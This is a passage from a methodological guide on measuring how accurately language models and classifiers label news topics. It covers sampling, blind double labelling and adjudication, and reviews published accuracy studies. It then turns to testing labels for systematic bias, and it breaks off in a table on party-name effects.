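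Disagreement between two labellers is more informative about their accuracy than agreement. If each story has only one correct label, at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. When they disagree on 15% of stories, their average error rate is therefore at least 7.5%, and their average accuracy is at most 92.5%. Their agreement on the other 85% doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because they could both have chosen the same wrong label for any of those stories.

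Only a direct check can show how often the agreed labels are wrong. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* collects several such checks of MEDLINE, and the results vary widely. It reports that human indexers missed only about 3% of randomised controlled trials. But 8% of articles with the heading for the apple genus, *Malus*, were about something else called "apple", such as a brand. For "overdiagnosis", a heading introduced in 2021, 26.8% of the articles were about a different topic, such as misdiagnosis. The heading "papilledema", a swelling of the optic nerve, was wrong in 41% of the case reports examined.

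An evaluator can do the same on a small scale by asking an experienced editor to reread some stories on which both labellers agreed. If the editor finds no mistakes in 100 of them, the true error rate among agreed labels is probably below 3%.

### How many stories to label

The sample should come at random from everything the aggregator labelled, including stories that few people saw. It should also cover several weeks, because an election or a war can dominate a single day. The number of stories depends on how precise the result must be. For 95% confidence, it is

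n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected accuracy and E is the acceptable margin of error. If accuracy is about 80% and the margin is 3 percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03², or 683. The last column of the table shows how many stories such a sample would contain, on average, from a category that makes up 1% of the news.

| Margin of error | Stories needed | Stories from a 1% category |
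|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 246 | 2 |
| 3 points | 683 | 7 |
| 2 points | 1,537 | 15 |
| 1 point | 6,147 | 61 |

The size of the archive has almost no effect on the sample size needed, so 683 stories are enough whether the aggregator labels 4,000 articles a day or 400,000. But if 100 of the sampled articles are near-duplicate versions of one agency report, the model will probably label them all alike, and together they provide little more information than one article. Sampling a single article from each story avoids this.

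A sample of 683 stories is large enough to measure overall accuracy but far too small to measure how well the model labels a rare category. Suppose environment stories make up 1% of the news and the model finds five of the seven in the sample. Its measured recall is 71%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%. Measuring recall to within about 10 points takes up to 97 environment stories, which would require a purely random sample of about 9,700 stories.

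Sampling rare categories separately provides enough examples with far less labelling. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, Törnberg and Chueri (2026) used GPT-4.1 to score politicians' tweets from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil). Only about 0.5% of the tweets scored 3, so a random sample of 1,200 would have contained about six. They instead selected 150 tweets scored 3, 150 scored 0, and 450 each scored 1 and 2, and had people code them without seeing the model's scores. Because this sample contained far more borderline cases than the full collection, they weighted the results to match the real proportions, which raised the kappa between the model and the coders from 0.74 to 0.80.

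Forgetting the weights can cause a much larger error in recall. Imagine an archive of 100,000 stories in which the model has labelled 1,000 as environment. The evaluator samples from both groups:

| Model's label | Stories in archive | Stories sampled | About the environment | Estimate for archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 800 |
| Anything else | 99,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |

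The model found 160 of the 170 environment stories in the sample, an apparent recall of 94%. In the archive, it found about 800 of 1,790, or 45%. Recall is lower in the archive because each of the 10 missed stories in the sample represents 99 archive stories, while each of the 160 correct ones represents five.

Even the 45% is imprecise because it depends heavily on those 10 stories. The true recall could plausibly be between about 31% and 63%. The evaluator can narrow this range by splitting the second group. Stories that contain words such as "emissions" or "pollution" but have another label probably include many of the missed ones, so they should have a larger sample of their own. The remaining stories still need some sampling because a keyword search will also miss some relevant stories.

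### Blind labelling and adjudication

Two people should label every story in the sample independently. Törnberg and Chueri had GPT-4.1-mini sort tweets by topic, and checked its labels by having two coders label 204 tweets without seeing each other's labels or the model's. If labellers can see the model's label, they may accept it whenever it seems reasonable, which raises the model's score without its labels being any more accurate. Publishers' section names can influence labellers in the same way. Labellers should still see as much of the article as the rules require them to judge. In LILACS, records with an abstract had a median consistency of 33%, compared with 18% for those without.

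Having two people label each of 683 stories takes 1,366 decisions, or about 23 hours at a minute each. Törnberg and Chueri's coders disagreed about the topic of 15% of the tweets they both labelled. At that rate, the news labellers would disagree on about 104 stories.

A third person, the adjudicator, then settles these. The adjudicator needs the article, the definitions and both labels, but not the model's label. It also helps to record why each dispute arose. *Errors in Knowledge Organization (KO)* quotes a list of five kinds of indexing error by Lancaster, a library scientist, which can serve as a checklist:

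- breaking the indexing policy
- misusing the vocabulary
- choosing a term at the wrong level of detail
- choosing an obviously incorrect term
- omitting an important term

For news, the list needs one more item, because sometimes neither labeller has made a mistake. The invented examples below use the definitions of economy and environment written for the steelworks story.

| Headline | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Final label | Reason |
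|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders steelworks to cut emissions | Environment | Economy | Environment | Labeller 2 overlooked the rule on court rulings |
| Amazon to open two warehouses | Environment | Economy | Economy | Labeller 1 thought of the rainforest |
| Drought doubles the price of bread | Environment | Economy | Either | The definitions do not settle it |

The first two disputes are mistakes that the adjudicator can correct. The drought story shows a gap in the definitions, since the damage to the land and the rise in prices have both already happened. If the operator closes the gap with a new rule, the labellers have to recheck every story in the sample that the rule might affect, including those they agreed on. Otherwise, some reference labels will follow the old definitions and some the new. If the operator leaves the gap, the reference should list both labels as acceptable.

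The file should keep the two original labels alongside the final one. Without them, nobody can later calculate how often the labellers agreed or check whether the stories the model mislabelled were ones that people also found difficult.

### Scoring the disputed stories

Some researchers skip adjudication and score the model only on the items where both labellers agreed. Törnberg and Chueri did this for their main result on topics, calling it standard practice. Their coders agreed on 173 of the 204 tweets that both had labelled. They also published the figures for all 204, so readers can see how excluding the disagreements affects the result.

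| Tweets scored | Compared with | Model's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 173 on which the coders agreed | Their shared label | 0.80 |
| All 204 | Coder 1 | 0.78 |
| All 204 | Coder 2 | 0.71 |

On the 173 agreed tweets, the model chose the same label as the coders 143 times, an accuracy of 82.7%. The coders disagreed on the other 31, so the model could match at most one coder on each. Even if it always matched one, its accuracy over all 204 tweets, averaged between the two coders, would be 77.7%. Leaving out the disputed tweets therefore raised the score by at least five points.

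Working backwards from the kappas suggests that the model matched one of the coders on nearly all of the 31 disputed tweets, coder 1 on about 22 and coder 2 on about nine. Many of its labels for these difficult cases may therefore have been correct. An adjudicator could have decided which were. Depending on those decisions, the model's accuracy on all 204 tweets would have been anywhere from 70% to 85%, a range that the single figure of 82.7% does not show.

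Dropping disputed items also distorts the comparison with people. Törnberg and Chueri give a kappa of 0.85 between the two coders on all 204 tweets. This isn't comparable with the model's 0.80, which covers only the 173 easier tweets on which the coders agreed. The 0.85 is also probably an error. The coders agreed on 84.8% of the tweets, and kappa must be lower than that because it corrects for chance agreement. With nine topics of similar size, it would be about 0.83. The fair comparison is between that figure and the model's 0.78 and 0.71.

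In a news sample, disputed stories would cluster in categories with unclear boundaries, so dropping them would change some scores far more than others. In the invented example of 1,000 stories, the model found 8 of the 40 environment stories, a recall of 20%. Suppose people disagreed about 20 of the 40, mostly court rulings and energy stories, and the model found only one of those. Dropping them would leave it with 7 of 20, a recall of 35%. The scores for sport would barely change, because people rarely disagree about which stories are sport.

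The evaluator can score every story against its final label, accepting either label where the adjudicator accepted both, and report results separately for agreed and disputed stories. Poor results only on disputed stories may mean the model needs better topic definitions, while poor results on agreed stories mean it is mislabelling stories that people find easy to label.

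## Measuring how often language models mislabel news

Evaluators find a model's error rate by counting how often its labels differ from reference labels, and the result depends heavily on the test. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, sort 250 BBC articles into business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology, and 98.4% of its labels were right. In *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, Puschmann and Meyer (2026) asked the same model whether German articles were about particular issues, such as inflation or the invasion of Ukraine, and 86% of its answers were right. When Sobhy used it to predict which of seven sections French publishers had chosen for their articles, it was right 77.8% of the time.

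The BBC test was easy because its five categories rarely overlap. Its articles have also been public since about 2006, so they may have been in the models' training data. An aggregator with 17 categories, or with labels that must match publishers' own sections, will probably get results closer to those on the harder tests.

### GPT-4o on the 17 IPTC topics

Kuzman and Ljubešić tested zero-shot labelling with the top level of Media Topics. GPT-4o first labelled 8,000 news texts from the web, 2,000 each in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian. They used these labels to select up to 18 texts per topic in each language, 1,199 in total. An annotator then labelled the selected texts using the same topic descriptions, but rejected 70, mostly because they had no clear topic or consisted of several texts run together. On the remaining 1,129, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.731 and a micro-F1 of 0.722,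 so it disagreed with the annotator on about 28% of the texts.

That result looks less poor when compared with how often people disagreed. Two people labelled 339 of the texts, and GPT-4o and the first annotator each labelled those texts again without seeing their earlier labels. The percentages in the table are converted from alpha, assuming that all 17 topics were equally common.

| Labels compared | Alpha | Approximate agreement |
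|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 0.728 | 74% |
| Annotator 1 and GPT-4o | 0.693 | 71% |
| Annotator 2 and GPT-4o | 0.752 | 77% |
| Annotator 1, first and second attempt | 0.796 | 81% |
| GPT-4o, first and second attempt | 0.934 | 94% |

GPT-4o agreed with the two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. It agreed less with annotator 1, who supplied the reference labels, than with annotator 2. If annotator 2 had labelled the whole test set instead, GPT-4o's score would probably have been five or six points higher.

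A language model can give an article the same label every time and still be wrong. Puschmann and Meyer asked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 three times whether each of 944 German articles was political. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times for 98% of the articles and Claude for 99%, yet 11% of GPT-4o's answers and 13% of Claude's were wrong.

The economy category was hard for both people and GPT-4o, which suggests a problem with the category itself. For religion, society, and lifestyle and leisure, the two people agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4o. The problem in those categories seems to lie with the model, and a better prompt or model might help.

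The small classifier that Kuzman and Ljubešić trained on GPT-4o's labels had a macro-F1 of 0.746, slightly better than GPT-4o itself. Its F1 was only 0.59 to 0.62 for economy, human interest, and lifestyle and leisure, but it reached 0.94 for weather, even though under 1% of its training texts were about weather. How easy a category is to recognise evidently matters more than how many training examples it has.

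Choosing the test texts by GPT-4o's own labels helped find enough examples of rare topics, but it also meant that each of those labels appears about equally often. GPT-4o's micro-F1 on this test is therefore roughly the plain average of its precision over the 17 topics. Ordinary news has far more sport than weather, so overall accuracy there would be different.

The effect on recall is larger. In a random sample from the same collection, GPT-4o labelled about 15% of texts as sport and under 1% as weather. At those rates, it would have labelled about 300 of the 2,000 texts in each language as sport and fewer than 20 as weather. The test included 18 of those labelled sport and nearly all of those labelled weather. A weather report mislabelled as sport therefore had about a one in 17 chance of being in the test, while one labelled correctly was almost certain to be included. Without weights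 to correct for this, measured recall for weather is probably too high.

The test is also somewhat easier than live use because it excludes the texts with no clear topic, about 4% of the 1,199. An aggregator still has to assign such articles to a category.

### Predicting a publisher's section

Sobhy's benchmark, FrenchNews-7, uses the sections publishers chose for their articles as the reference labels. Sobhy trained a classifier based on CamemBERT, a small French language model, on articles from 13 publishers. The main test used 2,100 articles from four other publishers (Libération, BFMTV, Le Nouvel Obs and Franceinfo), with 300 from each of the seven sections. Testing on publishers absent from the training data resembles what happens when an aggregator adds a publisher.

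The classifier's accuracy was 0.799. Three LLMs labelled the same articles zero-shot, using one-sentence definitions of the sections. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.753, Mistral Small 3.2 scored 0.772 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.778. The classifier's lead is small but probably real. Sobhy trained it five times from different random starting points, and even the worst version had a macro-F1 of 0.786, compared with 0.775 for the best LLM.

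The table shows recall for each section, in per cent.

| Publisher's section | Fine-tuned classifier | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral Small 3.2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politique | 87.0 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 90.7 |
| International | 86.7 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 93.0 |
| Culture & Loisirs | 82.7 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| Sport | 86.7 | 75.6 | 87.0 | 88.3 |
| Sciences & Technologies | 83.3 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
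| Société | 81.0 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 67.3 |
| Économie | 51.7 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

Llama 3.3 had a higher average recall than the classifier on the first five sections, 87.7% against 85.3%. It did worse overall because of Société and Économie, whose boundaries are the least clear from a short definition.

Économie was the worst section for every model. Of its 300 articles, the classifier labelled 64 as Société and 37 as Politique. To find out whether the text contained enough information to do better, Sobhy had a person label 270 articles from all seven sections without seeing the web address or the publisher's name. The person's labels matched the publisher's on 82.6% of them, but on only 22 of the 40 from Économie (55%). On the other six sections, the person's labels matched 87% of the time, and the classifier's average recall was 85%.

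Sobhy takes this as a sign that the low recall for Économie is due more to editors' habits than to the model's weaknesses. For example, an article about a pension strike could reasonably go under economy, politics or society, and the model can't tell from the text which one a particular newspaper's editors would choose. The explanation is plausible, but 40 articles are too few to settle it. The person's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 40% to 69%, so a model might still have room to improve.

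Adding examples to the prompt did not help. With seven labelled articles, one per section, macro-F1 fell from 0.758 to 0.756 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.771 to 0.761 for Llama 3.3. Five examples made no useful difference either. One article per section can hardly show where one section ends and another begins, and these examples came from the 13 training publishers, so they could not show the habits of the four new ones. Examples of disputed cases, or definitions with explicit rules for such cases, might work better.

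### Known publishers and other years

The classifier had an accuracy of 0.860 on 13,146 unseen articles from the 13 publishers in its training data, and 0.799 on articles from new publishers. Because the two tests contain different proportions of each section, average recall over the seven sections is a fairer comparison, and it fell from 0.851 to 0.799. The comparison is still imperfect because GPT-OSS-120B labelled about 28% of the articles from the known publishers, as the web addresses of those articles did not identify a section.

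The drop does not seem to come from the classifier having learned the habits of Le Monde, which supplied 38% of the articles. When Sobhy cut Le Monde's share of the training data to the size of the next largest publisher's, macro-F1 on the new publishers hardly changed, rising from 0.799 to 0.802.

Results also varied among the known publishers. Accuracy ranged from 80.4% for Slate.fr to 93.9% for the JDD, a Sunday newspaper. Reported macro-F1 varied more, from 0.626 for the broadcaster TF1 INFO to 0.906 for the regional newspaper Ouest-France, partly because the calculation gave an F1 of zero to sections with no test articles. TF1 INFO had no sport articles in the test, and averaging its other six sections raises its score to 0.73. The JDD had no science articles, and the same correction raises its score from 0.69 to 0.81. Comparisons of publishers by macro-F1 should leave out such sections.

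Sobhy also ran the classifier on 100,000 more articles from the same publishers, issued between 2022 and 2025. Accuracy was 82.1% on the 63,245 articles whose web address identified a section, and Sobhy used this figure to simulate how errors affect trends. Recall was 96.9% for Sport and 57.2% for Économie. For Sciences & Technologies it was 59.8%, compared with 83.3% in the test on new publishers.

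Sobhy attributes the poor result for science partly to the section's rarity, but rarity alone cannot lower recall, which depends only on articles within the section. The other suggested cause, that publishers' web addresses identify science articles less reliably in this larger sample, is more convincing.

The 82.1% figure is probably too high for the full 100,000 articles. Those without a usable address included more from Société and Économie, where the classifier is weak, and fewer from Sport, where it is strong. The test also doesn't show how well the classifier would label future news, because its training articles ran into 2026 and covered the same years as the test articles. A proper test would train the classifier on articles up to a certain date and score it only on later ones.

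### How the news mix changes precision

Precision depends on how common a category is, even if the model's error rates for each category stay the same. In the balanced test, Société had a precision of 0.577. It made up one seventh of that test but 22% of Sobhy's full collection. The table shows the results for 2,100 articles if 22% were Société and the error rates did not change.

| | Balanced test | Société at 22% |
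|---|---|---|
| Articles from Société | 300 | 462 |
| Of these, labelled Société (81%) | 243 | 374 |
| Articles from other sections | 1,800 | 1,638 |
| Of these, labelled Société (9.9%) | 178 | 162 |
| Precision | 243 / 421 = 0.58 | 374 / 536 = 0.70 |

There are more correct labels because there are more Société articles to find, and fewer wrong ones because there are fewer other articles to mislabel. In general,

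precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the category's share of the news, r is its recall, and f is the share of other stories that wrongly receive the label. With the same r and f, precision would be about 0.30 on a site where Société was 5% of the news and 0.85 where it was 40%.

This calculation treats all the other sections alike, but the classifier gave the Société label to 21% of Économie articles and only about 7% of articles from Politique, International, Culture & Loisirs and Sport combined. Precision is 0.72 after adjusting for differences between sections and for each section's share of Sobhy's collection. It would be lower on a financial site, because more of the stories there are of the kind the classifier confuses with Société.

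The news mix can differ greatly between outlets, so a single precision figure would not suit both US broadcast networks and cable channels. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* that crime and a catch-all category filled about three quarters of the airtime on ABC, CBS and NBC, while cable channels spread their coverage across more political topics.

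Labels that are precise in testing can be much less precise when a topic is rare in the news. On five German issues, Puschmann and Meyer found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 had a precision of 0.98 to 0.99 and a recall of 0.80 to 0.84. They scored only the articles on which two human coders had agreed, which helps the models' scores. The published figures imply that roughly two thirds of the test articles were about the issue in question, and that the models wrongly applied the label to about 2% to 4% of the rest. If an issue made up 2% of an aggregator's stories and those rates held, precision would be only between a third and a half.

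The true figure might be better, because Puschmann and Meyer used topic-modelling software to select a balanced sample, and the unrelated articles in it may have been harder to tell apart from the relevant ones than ordinary news would be. An operator can check by reading 100 stories that carry the label in the live system.

For these narrow labels, recall was lower than precision, and the models missed 16% to 20% of the relevant articles. They applied the much broader label "political" too often, with recall of 0.94 to 0.97 but precision of 0.82 to 0.87.

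### Headlines, full text and language

Aggregators sometimes receive only a headline because the feed contains nothing more or the article is behind a paywall. To measure how much this impairs classification, Sobhy trained and tested classifiers with and without the body text, using articles from the known publishers.

| Classifier | Macro-F1, headline only | Macro-F1, headline and body |
|---|---|---|
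| Word and character counts | 0.721 | 0.812 |
| mBERT (multilingual) | 0.771 | 0.833 |
| CamemBERT (French) | 0.794 | 0.847 |

CamemBERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.2%, so it made about a third more errors. Accuracy fell further for the classifier that only counts words and short strings of characters, presumably because a headline contains so few of them.

Most of the benefit comes from the start of the article. CamemBERT reads only the first 512 tokens, and a newer French model that can read 1,024 gained just 0.4 points of macro-F1 from the additional text. An aggregator that already has the first few paragraphs therefore has little reason to pay for a model to read the rest, except for long features with misleading openings.

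Language had less effect than one might expect, at least among European languages. In Kuzman and Ljubešić's test, GPT-4o's macro-F1 ranged from 0.702 for Catalan to 0.748 for Slovenian. They also trained small classifiers on 5,000 texts in a single language and tested them on the other three languages in the test. The classifier trained on Croatian scored higher on Greek news (0.739) than the one trained on Greek (0.706).

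Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues compared nine LLMs with the fine-tuned classifier on the Croatian and Slovenian parts of the same news test, and the classifier beat most of them. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the strongest LLMs across the whole study, which also included parliamentary speeches and other kinds of web text.

The study has English speeches, which an expert had sorted into 22 policy topics, but no English news. Macro-F1 on the English speeches was 3 to 10 points higher than the average for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian speeches. The gap was 5 points for GPT-5 and 10 for Qwen 3, a much smaller model. Part of the gap may come from differences between the debates, because the speeches were not translations of one another.

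A low score in a less well-resourced language may have causes other than the language. Hoque, Hassain and colleagues (2026), in *Bengali Text Classification*, fine-tuned three small LLMs to sort articles from the newspaper Prothom Alo into nine categories, with accuracies of 53%, 56% and 72%. But three of the categories describe a place ("Bangladesh" and "International") or a form ("Opinion") rather than a topic. The best model's F1 was lowest for Opinion, at 59%, and highest for sport, at 83%. Hoque and colleagues also cite an older, simpler neural network that reached 95% accuracy on Prothom Alo articles. If that test was at all similar, the choice of models and training method explains more of the poor result than Bengali does.

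### Labelling many articles in one prompt

Putting several articles into one prompt saves money because the instructions and category definitions appear only once, but it also creates a new source of error. Chen and colleagues tested 16 LLMs on eight simple tasks, including counting how many BBC articles in a set were about technology. They first gave a group of comparison models one article at a time, and the models labelled 97.2% to 99.2% of the articles correctly. They then kept only the articles that all these models had labelled correctly and put between two and 200 of them into a single prompt.

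Across the eight tasks, performance declined slightly with batches of about 20 to 100 items and sharply with larger ones. No model gave the right total more than 40% of the time with 1,000 items, a batch size that the other tasks allowed but the news task did not. Changing the order of the items made little difference.

These figures overstate how many individual labels were wrong, because a model had to get the total exactly right. If each label had a 99% chance of being correct, and errors were independent, a batch of 100 would be free of errors only 37% of the time. An aggregator uses the individual labels, so 99 correct out of 100 would be excellent.

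Some failures were much worse than that. Chen and colleagues asked 12 of the models to label every item as well as give the total. In batches with at least one wrong label, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 5.5 wrong labels and Grok 4 Fast averaged 117. These averages cover all eight tasks, some of which used far larger batches than the news task. In 171 of 4,620 runs, the model returned labels for only some of the items, and it suggested splitting the batch in just 27 of those runs.

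The number of items affected success more than the amount of text did. Adding irrelevant sentences that more than doubled the average item length had little effect. A model may therefore label a batch of ten long articles more reliably than one of 100 headlines, even if the headlines use fewer tokens.

An operator who labels articles in batches can give each article an identifier and have a program check that every identifier comes back exactly once. This catches missing labels but not wrong ones. To measure how often labels are wrong, the operator can have the model label a few hundred stories both singly and in batches, and compare each set with the reference labels.

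### Why a stronger model may not score higher

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small. Companies have since released much more capable models, which may make far fewer labelling errors. Whether a test would show this depends on its reference labels.

Chen and colleagues removed from their batch tasks any item on which the comparison models failed. On the remaining items, more capable models clearly did better. Averaged over all tasks and batch sizes, GPT-5 gave the right total 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%, compared with 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on human-labelled tests, GPT-5 did not always score higher.

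Disputed reference labels can hide an improvement. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 stories, 200 have two equally good labels, and the reference contains one of the two by chance. An old model labels 90% of the other 800 correctly, and a new one 98%. Each model matches the reference on about half of the disputed stories.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 800 clear stories | 720 | 784 |
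| Matches on the 200 disputed stories | 100 | 100 |
| Measured accuracy | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Real errors, on clear stories | 80 | 16 |
| Measured errors | 180 | 116 |

The new model makes 80% fewer real errors, but the measured number falls by only 36%. Even a perfect model would score just 90%.

The results from Kuzman and Ljubešić allow a rough estimate of the highest agreement a model could reach on the IPTC topics. Annotator 1 gave the same label twice for about 81% of the texts. If the inconsistency came from a minority of texts that were equally likely to get either of two labels, a model that always chose the annotator's most likely label would match about 81% of the reference labels. If it was spread evenly over all the texts, the model could match up to 90%. GPT-4o matched 72%, so a stronger model could improve by nine points or more before reaching the limit.

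There may be much less room for improvement on the French economy articles. A model that labelled them exactly as the blinded annotator did would have a recall of 55%, barely above the classifier's 51.7%. To score higher, a model would need to know each newspaper's labelling habits, which it could not learn by understanding the article better. A more capable model could even score lower if it more reliably chose the article's main subject where the publisher had based the label on something else.

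Whether those habits matter to an aggregator depends on what the label is for. If the label has to reproduce the publisher's section, a mismatch is an error, and the obvious fix is to use the section in the web address when there is one. If the label is meant to tell readers what a story is about, many of the mismatches are not errors.

Even without a perfect reference, a direct comparison can show whether a new model is better for the second purpose. The evaluator runs both models on the same random sample and sets aside the stories they label alike, since these cannot affect which model does better. If the models agree on 600 of 683 stories, 83 are left. An editor then sees each of these with the two labels in random order, without knowing which model produced which, and marks one, both or neither as acceptable. Suppose the editor accepts only the new model's label for 40 stories, only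 the old model's for 15, and both or neither for 28. The new model is then better by a net 25 stories, or 3.7% of the sample, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance.

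## Testing for systematic bias in the labels

A model's error rate does not show whether its errors are random or systematic. Random errors go both ways between two categories and affect every publisher's stories alike. Systematic errors, or biases, consistently favour one category, source, group or language, so they do not average out as more stories are checked. The table compares two models using invented results for 500 politics stories and 500 crime stories.

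| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Politics stories labelled crime | 50 | 90 |
| Crime stories labelled politics | 50 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Stories labelled crime | 500 | 580 |

Models A and B each make 100 errors, but Model A's errors cancel out in a count of crime stories, while Model B's inflate the count by 16%. Model A could still be biased by publisher. If 40 of the 50 politics stories it labelled crime came from one tabloid, much of that tabloid's political reporting would be missing from the politics page, and a confusion table that combines all publishers would not show this.

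Evaluators should compare error rates as well as numbers of errors. If a model sorts 900 politics stories and 100 crime stories, and mislabels 10% of each category as the other, it will label 90 politics stories as crime and 10 crime stories as politics. It will then count 180 crime stories instead of 100, although it is equally accurate on both categories.

Some models make one-sided errors. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested how well models sorted events in Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories, including battles, protests and violence against civilians. The event descriptions and reference labels came from ACLED, a project that records political violence. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, labelled up to 18.3% of battles as violence against civilians but never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. *ConfliBERT* (2024) reports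 that Gemma, Llama and Qwen models all under-counted bombings in a database of terrorist attacks, while their counts of rare types of attack, such as hijackings, were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

### Comparing error rates between groups

The most direct test for bias uses the human reference sample:

1. Record each story's outlet and language, and the groups of people it mentions.
2. For each category, calculate recall and the share of other stories that wrongly receive the label, separately for every outlet, language and group.
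3. Compare these rates within a category. A sports site will have a higher overall accuracy than a business site simply because sport is easier to label.
4. Read the errors behind any large gap, to see whether the model or the reference is wrong.

Testing for systematic bias takes more stories than measuring overall accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model mislabels 20% of the stories about one group and 10% of those about another, an evaluator needs about 200 stories on each. A random sample will rarely contain that many about a minority group, so the evaluator has to sample stories about each group separately. Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about one outlet in a set of 25 will appear unusual by chance.

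Software can help find stories that mention a group, but it misses some and wrongly flags others. Sobhy (2026), in *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, searched 902,111 French headlines from 25 outlets for 219 terms referring to 12 groups. When checked, this word list found 67% of the headlines about migrants but only 49% of those about workers. About 30% of the headlines it flagged as mentioning Jews were flagged wrongly. An evaluator who relied on such a list would test the model mainly on stories that name a group in the most obvious way.

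Muki and Owolabi made this comparison using 1,000 events from each country, half involving state actors, such as the army and police, and half involving other armed groups. The table gives the results for the label "violence against civilians" in Nigeria. A negative number means the rate was lower for state actors.

| Model | Gap in recall (points) | Gap in wrongly given labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
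| Mistral 7B | −22.5 | −5.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −12.5 | −7.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | −17.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.2 | +2.6 |
| AfroConfliBERT | −4.0 | −0.6 |

Mistral and OLMo missed violence against civilians much more often when the actor was the army or the police than when it was a non-state group. Llama missed it equally often for both, but wrongly applied the label to non-state groups far more often. These gaps are too large to attribute to chance, unlike those for Gemma and AfroConfliBERT, a classifier that Muki and Owolabi fine-tuned on 81,104 African events. In Cameroon, Mistral's gap in recall disappeared and OLMo's reversed to 8.9 points, so an evaluator cannot assume that a bias found in one country's news will appear in another's.

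Muki and Owolabi also compare how often each model gives the label to the two groups, and call the difference selection bias. That measure can mislead because the reference labels may contain the same difference. AfroConfliBERT gave the label to state actors in Nigeria 30.7 percentage points less often than to other groups, but it labelled 97.2% of the events correctly. Its 28 errors could account for at most 5.6 points of the gap, and the rest was already in the reference labels. An aggregator that finds more crime labels on stories about one group than another likewise needs to compare error rates before attributing the difference to the model.

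Groups should also come from the same test set where possible. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, tested seven LLMs on identifying the stance of political statements. Accuracy differed mainly between the three datasets and was similar across models and prompts. A gap in accuracy between groups from different datasets may therefore mean only that one dataset is harder.

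### Smaller languages and regions

The weakest results for language come from a model built for English. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested Laya, a small classifier that chooses among listed options, on short texts in 12 other languages. Guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. Laya's accuracy was 24% in Bengali, 36% in Tamil and 38% in Hindi, compared with 82% in Portuguese and 85% in German. Each language had only 21 to 30 questions, written by an LLM, but the differences are too large for these limitations to explain them all.

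News results from larger models are less alarming, although they cover fewer languages. GPT-4o's scores on the 17 IPTC topics hardly differed between Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian. Those results are not evidence of how it would label news in Tamil. They also don't rule out a problem with Catalan stories about a particular minority, because such a problem may not show up in the average for the language.

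Region can affect accuracy even when the language stays the same. Every model that Muki and Owolabi tested was less accurate on events in Cameroon than in Nigeria. Mistral's accuracy was 70% in Cameroon and 79% in Nigeria. After they fine-tuned a Llama model on African events, its accuracy was 96% in Cameroon and 97% in Nigeria. Local training data seems to have nearly closed the gap, but the model had also learned ACLED's style of description, which would help less with ordinary news reports.

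*Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (Maheshwari and Raina, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for Nigerian news. A small classifier trained on news collections including those of the BBC and the New York Times correctly labelled 84.7% of articles in a Nigerian dataset and 63.2% of those in AG News, a widely used English-language test set. It had not been trained on either dataset. The two datasets have different categories, so this does not prove that the classifier is better at Nigerian news, but unfamiliar places and names did not prevent it from recognising the topics.

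### Changing one detail and relabelling

Comparing groups leaves open whether a model reacts to the group itself or to something else about the stories. A paired-text test answers this by changing a single detail:

1. Choose a few hundred stories, including some near the boundary between two categories.
2. Make copies that differ only in the party, outlet or nationality they name, and one copy with a neutral phrase such as "a party".
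3. Have a person check that every version is plausible and deserves the same topic label. Replacing Apple with Shell could change the subject of a story as well as the name in it.
4. Label every copy in a separate request, and label the originals twice to see how often labels change without any edit.
5. Count the changes in each direction.

Suppose an operator takes 200 stories about tax proposals and replaces the name of a conservative party with that of a green one. If 14 labels change from economy to environment and two change the other way, the party name is almost certainly responsible, since random changes would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. Eight changes in each direction would look like random variation.

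In the best-known experiment of this kind on LLM labelling, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (*Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, 2024) repeated a 2018 study in which ten people had judged 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. The earlier researchers had removed the party names and randomly added one of four parties, or none, to each statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave all five versions of each statement to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and asked whether each was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. They ran every version ten times with the models' randomness setting at zero.

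| Party added to the statement | Change in positive labels (points) | Change in negative labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

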